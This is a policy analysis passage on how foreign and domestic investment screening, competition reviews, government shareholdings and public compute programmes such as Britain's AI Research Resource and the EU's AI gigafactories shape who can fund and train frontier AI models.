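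A better test would compare similar start-ups with and without American investors, and account for good investors choosing promising companies. Nobody appears to have done this for Chinese AI. The nearest evidence concerns Chinese investors in American biotechnology. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, report that start-ups with Chinese investors were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China than those without. When the United States tightened screening in 2018, start-ups that had relied on Chinese backers became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other companies, especially if a Chinese investor had led their funding. So an investor's services can be hard to replace. But a Chinese developer that wants to sell in China has many domestic investors who know the market, and HSG kept its people and their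 experience when it separated from Sequoia.

The rules also allow many contacts between American investors and Chinese founders. American venture capitalists who no longer invest in China still spend weeks at a time visiting founders there, according to The Information. Founders can get advice and introductions from these visits, though investors with a stake have more reason to provide them. In 2023, observers quoted in The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* expected Chinese start-ups to miss American know-how but thought China's investment industry would not suffer too badly.

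### Studies of inbound screening

Economists have better data on inbound screening because it is older. Most use difference-in-differences. They measure how funding or patenting changed in the industries that a new rule affected, then subtract the change over the same period in industries it did not affect. The result is the estimated effect, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

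Paine applied this method to the 2018 reform that let CFIUS review small venture investments, and Paine and colleagues summarise the results. Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected American industries than in the comparison industries. The total number of start-ups that received venture funding in the affected industries fell by 10%. That drop is surprisingly large, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about a tenth of the funding rounds, and losing 39% of those would have reduced the total by only about 4%.

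The rest of the fall seems to come from American investors. Venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese partners cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. They had lost partners who shared the risk and provided access to the Chinese market. The start-ups that received a first round of funding were also less innovative on average than those funded before.

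*Shielding or Stifling* (2025) examines acquisitions that CFIUS blocked between 2008 and 2017. After news of the first blocked deal in a sector, start-ups in that sector produced 18.26% fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years. Because CFIUS works in secret, the study treats the news as a surprise. But the estimate would be too high if CFIUS tended to block deals in sectors that were already struggling.

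*Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) compares venture deals across European countries, sectors and dates. After a country began to screen a sector, cross-border venture deals in that sector fell by about 21%, and late-stage deals by about 37%. The paper estimates that Europe lost about 2,000 deals between 2007 and 2022, while 7,200 took place in the screened sectors. Governments prohibited only about 1% of the deals they screened, so the paper attributes most of the loss to uncertainty and legal costs. However, its method cannot distinguish harmless deals from dangerous ones that screening rightly deterred.

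The results only partly fit the security purpose of screening. Deals involving investors from outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, fell by roughly 60% in the quarterly data, much more than other deals. But the decline came mainly from purely financial investors. Governments have most reason to fear strategic investors, who want a particular technology, and deals with them did not change much in the yearly data, although there were too few for a firm estimate. The main estimates also stop before the pandemic, so they don't cover the large expansion of screening between 2020 and 2022.

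None of these studies estimates effects for AI separately. The European data include AI among 35 screened fields, but Eichenauer and colleagues did not estimate effects by sector, and the detailed American evidence is about biotechnology. The studies also cover ordinary start-ups, whereas OpenAI can raise tens of billions of dollars from American companies. If the results carry over to AI, screening probably matters most to a possible challenger that needs its second or third large investment. Screening could then protect the existing frontier developers from competition without affecting their work.

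The case for screening rests on evidence that foreign investors' home countries gain knowledge from the start-ups they fund. Paine and colleagues review a study of foreign companies that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. Patenting in the start-up's field later rose in the investor's home country, and the effect was two to three times as large for Chinese investors as for the average foreign investor. In biotechnology, Chinese start-ups had tended to advance in step with American ones that shared their investors, but after 2018 this link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. This is the closest any finding comes to showing that an investment rule slowed a rival's work. It may not apply to frontier AI, because a drug company can learn a great deal from one competitor's trial results, while frontier AI developers also need enormous amounts of compute.

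### What the restrictions cost

A country that screens foreign investment loses capital, as the American and European studies found, and some of the loss falls on companies that no foreign investor had approached. Outbound rules cost the investors instead. American funds that avoid Chinese AI give up the chance of gains like Benchmark's on Manus, and other investors may take their place. Some American business groups worry that foreign firms could take any market share that American firms lose in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. While the rules were being drafted, American venture capitalists argued to the Treasury that pension funds and other Americans could still invest in foreign venture funds that back the same Chinese companies, and that American venture firms would lose insight into the market.

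Compliance takes time even when a deal is legal. The Treasury has answered more than 50 frequently asked questions about the current rules. Rhodium Group explains that under the Treasury's October proposal, a deal that investors would otherwise only have to report would become illegal if the target or any affiliate is on certain US government lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An investor would have to trace the target's whole corporate family. WireScreen identified eighteen government bodies behind one start-up, which suggests how much work that could be. Legal fees also take up a larger share of small deals. Eichenauer and colleagues found that the average deal grew larger in screened sectors, as one would expect if investors had given up on the smallest deals.

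Restrictions can also cause companies to move, as Manus did, and provoke countermeasures. China's rules of June 2026 cover sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero warned that this could cut European companies off from Chinese AI expertise, so the restrictions may also harm countries that imposed no ban. However, China had its own reasons to keep technology at home, so these rules are not all retaliation.

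Economists can measure the deals and patents lost to investment restrictions, but not the attacks or rival weapons that the restrictions may have prevented. Paine and colleagues describe a model that tries to weigh the economic losses against the security benefits. If leaked knowledge harms US security by the equivalent of 2.3% of GDP, a figure based on past spending on nuclear deterrence, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors could be justified. If the harm is assumed to be smaller, the same model implies that the barriers should be lowered.

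## Who reviews investors who are not foreign?

No American agency has the general job of reviewing how domestic investments in AI developers affect security or safety, although American companies pledged most of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round.

Even if CFIUS could review American investors, its national security test might not cover unsafe development. A model that helps people attack power grids arguably threatens national security, but the law requires the threat to arise from the transaction, and it seldom would.

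Domestic investors face some other checks. Competition authorities can examine deals, the government can become a shareholder, and securities regulators can require listed companies to publish information. None of these is meant to make AI development safe.

### Competition review of the cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

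The staff found that the agreements require developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call "circular spending". Developers get discounted compute, while the cloud companies get shares, a claim on revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a right to be consulted. The cloud companies also see technical and financial information about their partners' models, and may place engineers at those partners.

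A foreign investor with a small stake in an AI developer and access to its technical information would probably need to consider a CFIUS filing, but an American investor with the same stake and access does not, even though it may be building a competing model.

FTC staff worried that cloud companies might limit compute for developers other than their partners, and that contracts and technical barriers might make it hard for a developer to leave its cloud. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, because such a study has no law-enforcement purpose. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

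Companies must notify the American authorities before completing certain large mergers and acquisitions. But investors ordinarily don't have to notify them at the time they buy non-voting shares or make a loan that may later convert into shares. An FTC study found that the five largest technology companies had made 616 deals in about a decade without having to notify. Ninety-four of those exceeded the usual size threshold but fell outside the rules for other reasons. More recently, large companies have hired a start-up's leading staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. The authorities can still sue over a deal that didn't require notice, but they would have to show that it may substantially reduce competition.

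The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined control more closely. British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control and a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor one of these levels of control, or raises the investor to a higher one, if the target is also large enough in the United Kingdom.

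The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The law firm Macfarlanes notes suggestions at the time that Microsoft had an important role in Altman's return. On 5 March 2025, the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*). It had considered Microsoft's investment, its part in OpenAI's governance and its supply of compute (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*). It concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but that this had not increased to de facto control.

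Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the decision was only about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. So after fifteen months and a search through large volumes of internal documents, the CMA had not reached the question of whether the partnership harmed competition.

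Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic fell outside the rules for other reasons. In 2024 the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Amazon case because Anthropic's British sales were below the threshold, then £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of the relevant British markets was too small. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

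Turnover is a poor measure of a frontier developer's importance, because the developer may spend billions of dollars on training before it sells much. Tests of control also miss some of the influence an investor has when it is the developer's main supplier of compute. The inquiries may still have had some effect, since Macfarlanes points out that material aspects of the Microsoft partnership changed while the CMA was investigating. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity. But OpenAI wanted more chips than Microsoft was providing, so it might have sought this change without any inquiry.

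A competition authority with jurisdiction could block a partnership or order a cloud company to serve rival developers. Either action might change who can afford to train frontier models. But the authority could not demand better protection of model weights unless poor protection harmed competition.

### The government as a shareholder

A government can gain influence over a domestic company by owning part of it. By mid-2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, announced since January 2025, in which the US government took shares or rights to buy shares. Patterson and Mallaby explain in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that several departments made these deals and that no single law authorises them as a portfolio.

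The largest of these government stakes was in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Washington had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This gives Intel's other shareholders a reason to oppose selling that business, since the sale could dilute their holdings.

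The stake gives officials almost no formal control over Intel, but it has given them a reason to help the company. According to Patterson and Mallaby, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

The government has much stronger rights at US Steel, which the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought in June 2025. The government holds a golden share, a single share with veto rights. Decisions that need the president's consent include closing factories, moving production or jobs abroad, and moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2025). The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president appoint a director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) appointed a Commerce Department lawyer.

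The administration used the veto within about three months (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*). US Steel had planned to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. The White House confirmed to Transport Topics (2025) that it had blocked the plan by threatening to invoke the golden share, and the company kept the plant running. This is good evidence that a golden share can quickly change how a company operates.

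The legal basis for the golden share would be hard to reuse for a developer with only American investors, because the share was part of an agreement that settled the government's review of a foreign takeover. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, saw a conflict with the administration's own policy against open-ended mitigation agreements. Still, the case suggests that national security can be interpreted broadly. If it covers keeping a steel plant open in Illinois, it could easily cover protecting a frontier model from theft.

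### A public stake in OpenAI?

In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman had already been pitching the idea to officials in private, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, while AI companies faced scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to do the same, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced a completed deal since.

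There was also no legal route for giving citizens a share of OpenAI, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. Even the Intel deal is being challenged in a lawsuit, on the grounds that Congress must authorise the government to own part of a listed company. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might find the transaction unauthorised.

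The usual reasons for a government to take a stake in a company don't fit OpenAI well. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' count of such stakes, told Patterson and Mallaby that most of the deals went to strategically important industries that struggled to attract private capital. Frontier AI is strategically important, but private investors have been investing heavily in it. Patterson quoted Hillman as describing an OpenAI stake as closer to political insurance than industrial policy. Mallaby suspected that Altman wanted to signal government support before a stock market listing.

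A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it may need to restrain. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and says the government would want the company to grow. If officials delayed a dangerous model, the public's shares might lose value. A stake like the one in Intel would create this conflict without giving the government any new power over safety.

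### What a listing makes public

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, followed by regular financial reports. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed details of its compute spending, much of which outsiders could previously only estimate. Investors who acquire more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must also identify themselves publicly, whereas CFIUS keeps the filings it receives confidential.

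Securities regulators require companies to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. They do not decide whether a company is safe or its investors are suitable. Under rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of a frontier model's weights would probably qualify. A dangerous ability discovered in testing might not be material if the company expected it to have little effect on profits. Investors can sue over false statements, so a listed developer faces a legal risk if it advertises safety precautions that it doesn't take, though it can avoid that risk by promising less.

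Disclosure also depends on the developer choosing to list. OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026).

### Could a review demand safety measures?

An investment review could in principle require a developer to secure its weights or let outsiders test its models before release. To allow this in the United States, Congress would have to extend review to domestic investors and let officials consider dangers that exist regardless of who owns the shares. It would also have to authorise safety conditions and fund staff who can judge whether a developer is meeting them. British law already covers domestic buyers, but ministers can act only on a national security risk that arises from the acquisition, a limit CFIUS also faces.

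In the United States, state officials have used charity law to review a domestic company's ownership and influence how it develops AI. A non-profit controlled OpenAI when the company wanted to restructure in 2025, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Their conditions included that a safety committee answering to the non-profit could halt the release of a model, and that directors would put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. The attorneys general had this influence only because a charity was involved, so they could not have done the same to xAI or Meta.

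Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed getting similar powers through ownership. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, in shares. A seven-member commission would manage the shares in a public fund. The commission's duties would include promoting public safety, and one member would have to be an expert in AI safety. It would use its votes to block harmful decisions, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

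Half the votes would give the commission great influence over who sits on a developer's board. But shareholders do not normally vote on whether to start a training run or release a model, so the commission would have to work through directors. It would also have mixed incentives, because the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly in direct payments to citizens. At the fund's estimated value of $7 trillion, the payout would be $350 billion a year, and a 10% fall in AI shares would cut it by $35 billion. If the fund had to sell 5% of its shares each year to raise the cash, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

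Critics often object that politicians will use powers like these for political ends. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* criticises US Steel's charter for naming Donald Trump personally and giving him a veto over business decisions. A president with a golden share in an AI developer could block the release of a dangerous model, but could also press for one that flattered the government. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalising AI would speed up the merging of corporate and government power.

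Supporters of public control can reply that the risk of abuse depends on how the institution is designed. Under Sanders's bill, no party could hold more than four of the commission's seven seats, and the president would have to choose nominees from a list supplied by Congress. A review law could also state its criteria, require published reasons and allow court appeals. These safeguards would make abuse harder, though CFIUS shows that security reviews easily become secret. Cloud companies and large investors already influence frontier developers in private, so leaving the matter to them would still leave power concentrated.

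A harder objection to answer is that safety rules should not depend on investment deals at all. Google and Meta can pay for frontier models out of their other businesses, so a review of investments might never reach them. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly needed outside money. Safety conditions on investment would therefore burden the independent developers and spare their largest competitors. A general law can cover all of these companies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test those models and protect them against theft, whoever the providers' shareholders are.

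Deal reviews could let officials set conditions before training begins, because investors commit money before a developer buys or rents the chips for its next model. Developers that raise money often would also be reviewed often. A government that cannot pass a general law may be able to use powers it already has to review deals. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release.

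Developers and investors would probably restructure their deals to avoid a safety review, as the history of competition law suggests. They could use non-voting shares, loans, leases or discounted cloud services. A review would catch more of the deals that matter for frontier AI if it were based on how much compute a deal supplies rather than how many votes the investor gets. Such a review would be close to a general rule on large training runs, which a government could apply without waiting for anyone to invest.

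## How is public compute provided, and who gets it?

A government that supplies compute can choose who uses it, whereas one that screens investments can act only on deals that private parties propose. It usually grants users GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip used for one hour. But few governments own all the chips they offer, and private owners want something in return, such as payment or a share of the computing time. How much say a government has over who uses the chips therefore depends on how it gets them.

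### Four designs

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) comes closest to a purely state-owned service. The government paid for its main machine, Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol runs it. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, from the same generation as the H100. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) puts the capacity of the whole resource at 21 AI exaFLOPS, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Isambard-AI accounts for practically all of this, since its chips together provide about 21.6 exaFLOPS at Nvidia's most favourable 8-bit rating of just under 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Real training runs reach perhaps a tenth of that rating.

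Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026, planned to spend more than £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. It intended to rent some of the new capacity from cloud companies and build some with private partners, so AIRR may become less purely public as it grows.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States is a shared pool of computing, software and AI models, with no central machine. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies contribute time on supercomputers they already fund, and companies donate cloud credits, software and access to models. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. A pool like this can start quickly because it uses existing resources, but donors can stop giving or restrict how their gifts are used. OpenAI, for example,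 offered up to $1 million in model credits only for research on AI safety, evaluation and social impact. In 2025 the NSF began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

India subsidises the use of private chips. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. Cloud companies bid to supply GPU time at a set price, users choose a supplier through a government portal, and the government normally pays up to 40% of the bill. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the price after subsidy at less than ₹100 (about $1.15) per GPU-hour. The scheme had more than 38,000 chips by the end of 2025. Since users pay most of the cost, they have little reason to ask for more than they need, but a poor university department may be unable to afford its share. Developers the government picks to build Indian models get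 far more help. In April 2025 the government promised the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced a public–private partnership to build two supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox was to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and open in the first half of 2026, and Solstice was to have 100,000. In this kind of partnership, companies put up capital, the department provides a site, and both sides use the machine. The announcement did not specify who would own the chips or how the partners would divide the computing time.

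| Programme | Who owns the chips | Who may apply | Who decides | What users pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Public bodies | Researchers, public bodies and companies in the UK | Research officials; two government AI bodies for their own shares | Nothing |
| US NAIRR pilot | Federal agencies, universities and donor companies | US researchers and teachers; small companies with federal research grants | Reviewers coordinated by the NSF, within donors' terms | Nothing |
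| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | IndiaAI, part of the IT ministry | Usually at least 60% of the price |
| Solstice and Equinox | Not stated at the announcement | Not stated; Argonne's other machines are open to researchers worldwide | The department and its partners, in shares not stated | Not stated; nothing on Argonne's other machines if users publish their results |

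Canada combines several designs. Its C$2 billion strategy of December 2024 set aside up to C$1 billion for public machines, up to C$700 million to support private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute.

### Europe's AI factories

The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories", most built around one of these machines, which give small companies and start-ups free, customised support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A company new to supercomputers can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours quickly, on a first-come, first-served basis. A fast lane covers requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and expert reviewers assess larger requests.

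The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", each eventually three to four times as large as JUPITER. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into two sizes.

| | Medium sites (four) | Large sites (three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
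| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU has committed €1 billion in total to the opening phase of seven AI gigafactories. Another €4 billion for expansion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which could bring public funding to €10 billion, and the European Commission hopes private investors will add more than €20 billion. Most of the advertised €30 billion is therefore not guaranteed, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*.

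Each consortium has to finance its own site, including construction, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion. Public authorities promise to buy computing time there for five years once it opens. A guaranteed customer should make it easier for the consortium to borrow. The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a consortium with a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone to receive the full €1 billion.

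The public's share of computing time will depend on the price EuroHPC pays. At €2 per GPU-hour at a large site, for example, the minimum €400 million of EU and national money for the opening phase would buy 200 million GPU-hours, or 40 million a year. A site with 40,000 chips can supply about 350 million a year, so the public would get about a ninth of it. The share could well be smaller, because EuroHPC is buying managed services, which cost more than bare chips. At the large sites, it wants 60% of the time as development platforms for people who build models and 40% as ready-made AI services, which suit public administrations and small companies without AI staff.

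A ninth of such a site would still be a large resource for European researchers, but they could not count on using many chips at once. The tender requires the operator to provide a single undivided block of chips for training a very large model only "on a best-efforts basis", and commercial customers' work may come first.

The tender also includes rules similar to investment screening. A company under effective EU control must lead each consortium, and EuroHPC JU defines control much as CFIUS does, by looking at veto rights, board seats and commercial links as well as shareholdings. A public governance body must approve any substantial change of ownership and any access by users from outside the EU that might raise security concerns, even when those users rent capacity through a hyperscaler on the site.

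Hyperscalers may be major customers of the gigafactories, and the services they sell from there can be exempt from the tender's general sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the companies with enough demand to fill the sites are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EuroHPC requires bidders to show how they will widen their customer base over time, but operators may depend on hyperscalers for longer than planned if European demand grows slowly.

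### Delays to the gigafactories

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since consortia often submit complex bids at the last moment. An earlier informal call also drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, though those proposals did not commit anyone to spending billions of euros.

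In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that national governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidders for the large sites now have until 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, 2026). These bidders include a Spanish consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and other companies. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms have formed a group to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

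The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open their sites, so some may not supply compute until late 2028. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get hardware, so the first chips will probably be American.

### From an application to GPU-hours

Suppose a London start-up wants to train a 7-billion-parameter language model for chemistry on 3 trillion tokens. It applies for time on AIRR through Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies and controls part of AIRR.

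The start-up first checks that it is eligible. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires applicants to do substantial AI research and development in the UK and to work in a priority area, such as scientific discovery. Assessors then judge the start-up's relevance to British capability, growth plan, technical quality and need for a lot of compute.

To show that need, the start-up can use the rule of thumb for training compute:

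6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP

An Isambard-AI chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on this kind of work, a more cautious estimate than the 10¹⁵ used earlier. At the lower rate, it would perform 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the total would take about 87,500 GPU-hours. The start-up will also run experiments, and some of its runs will fail, so it asks for four times as much, 350,000 GPU-hours.

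If the assessors approve, Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on the start-up before giving it access. The start-up then has a budget of hours but no particular chips assigned to it. To train the model, its engineers submit a job that specifies how many chips they need and for how long. Scheduling software holds the job in a queue until enough chips are free. With 256 chips, the main training run takes about two weeks.

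Each day of that run uses 6,144 GPU-hours from the budget, even if badly written code leaves the chips idle half the time. If the run crashes, the start-up loses the work done since it last saved the model. A company without experienced engineers could therefore use up a large grant and get little from it. This is one reason AIRR and the European AI factories offer technical support along with the hours.

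### Requests for 67 million hours

The start-up's request would be typical. By June 2026, three months after opening this route, the unit had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in total, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That averages about 335,000 GPU-hours per application.

If all of Isambard-AI's chips ran without a break for a year, they would supply:

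5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

The applicants asked for the equivalent of about 1.4 years of Isambard-AI's full capacity. In practice they would need longer, because the supercomputer stops for maintenance and also serves universities, scientific programmes and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Once AIRR is twenty times as large, the same requests would take up about 7% of its annual capacity, though cheaper access on that scale would attract many more applicants.

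The 67 million GPU-hours requested are more than the companies would use if they had to pay. Applicants for free compute have good reason to ask for more than they expect to need, and some may have applied without a firm plan. At an assumed commercial price of $2 per GPU-hour, the requested compute would cost $134 million, and 200 young companies would be unlikely to spend that much of their own money. The requests are still good evidence that many British AI companies want more compute than they have.

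Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute available to the start-ups it supports. It does not appear to have published the amount before or after doubling, or how many of the 67 million hours it granted. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out an applicant's chance of success or tell whether a few companies received most of the compute.

### Equity and compute from one fund

Sovereign AI also runs a £500 million venture fund. According to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, it buys shares in companies at any stage from first funding to later growth, typically for £1 million to £10 million, and offers up to 1 million GPU-hours. In November 2026, for example, it and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a British AI chip designer (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)).

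A start-up can get a compute grant without selling shares to the government, and it does not have to find chips on the open market. The maximum grant is 1 million GPU-hours, worth $2 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or about as much as one of the fund's smaller investments. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, so the maximum grant would cover roughly a third of a similar run.

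The British fund has an interest in the success of the companies it owns shares in, though unlike the cloud companies that invest in AI developers, it has no commercial interest in filling its machines. The same unit also decides which start-ups get public compute, so an official might favour a portfolio company over a better applicant in which the government has no stake. Publishing each grant, with a short reason, would make such favouritism easier to detect.

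Combining the two kinds of support also has advantages. The unit learns a lot about a company before investing, and can use that knowledge to judge a request for compute. It can also help in ways a private investor cannot. It has up to £180 million for government contracts with small AI companies, and it refunds visa costs when the companies it supports hire researchers from abroad.

### Merit, commercial promise or national priority?

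Argonne gives most of the time on its existing machines to projects chosen for scientific merit. About 60% goes to INCITE, an annual competition in which specialists judge whether a project is important and whether its software can use a supercomputer well. These reviewers understand the science better than most officials and would be harder for companies to lobby. But an annual competition is slow for AI, where a team's plans may be out of date before it gets an answer. Reviewers may also prefer established researchers, whose ability is easier to judge.

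The UK Government's roadmap criticised compute allocation as slow, fragmented and too focused on keeping machines busy. It promised faster decisions and "big bets over small wins".

Selecting applicants for commercial promise brings in companies that would do badly in a contest between scientists. But the most promising start-ups are also the most likely to find private money. If a company would have rented the chips anyway, giving it free hours only saves its investors money. Sovereign AI's assessors ask whether an applicant needs a lot of compute, but an applicant can need a lot and still be able to pay for it. They would learn more from evidence that a company had tried and failed to raise the money than from a sales forecast.

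Allocating compute by national priorities lets an elected government support work that markets neglect, such as fusion research or testing models for dangerous abilities. But officials have to guess which projects will be useful, and the priorities can be too broad to help them choose. Sovereign AI's list, for example, covers compute efficiency, next-generation models, health, scientific discovery, trust and assurance, and systems with both civilian and military uses. Most ambitious AI start-ups could fit under at least one of these headings.

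India charges users 60% of the price of public compute. Users willing to pay this can have it, so officials make fewer judgements about whose work matters. Charging favours companies with money, so India makes exceptions for developers like Sarvam, and officials must choose these developers by some other standard.

Britain allocates public compute on different grounds for different users. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) has one track for short projects from a wide range of applicants and another for scientific missions. The AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI have reserved capacity, which they allocate themselves. This avoids having to compare a fusion simulation with a start-up's language model. Someone must still divide capacity between the tracks, though, and that decision may matter more than any panel's scores. Argonne publishes roughly how it divides its existing machines. In its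 roadmap, the British government promised the two government bodies dedicated access but did not specify how much.

Officials also have to choose between a few large grants and many small ones. A year of Isambard-AI could provide a million GPU-hours each to 47 start-ups, or 5,000 each to about 9,500 research teams. A team can learn a lot with 5,000 hours, for instance by adapting an existing model to its own data, but a company that wants to train a competitive model from scratch needs a large grant. The roadmap's principle of "inclusivity, but not equality" favours large grants, so most eligible users will get little time on the machine.

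## How much public compute would matter at the frontier?

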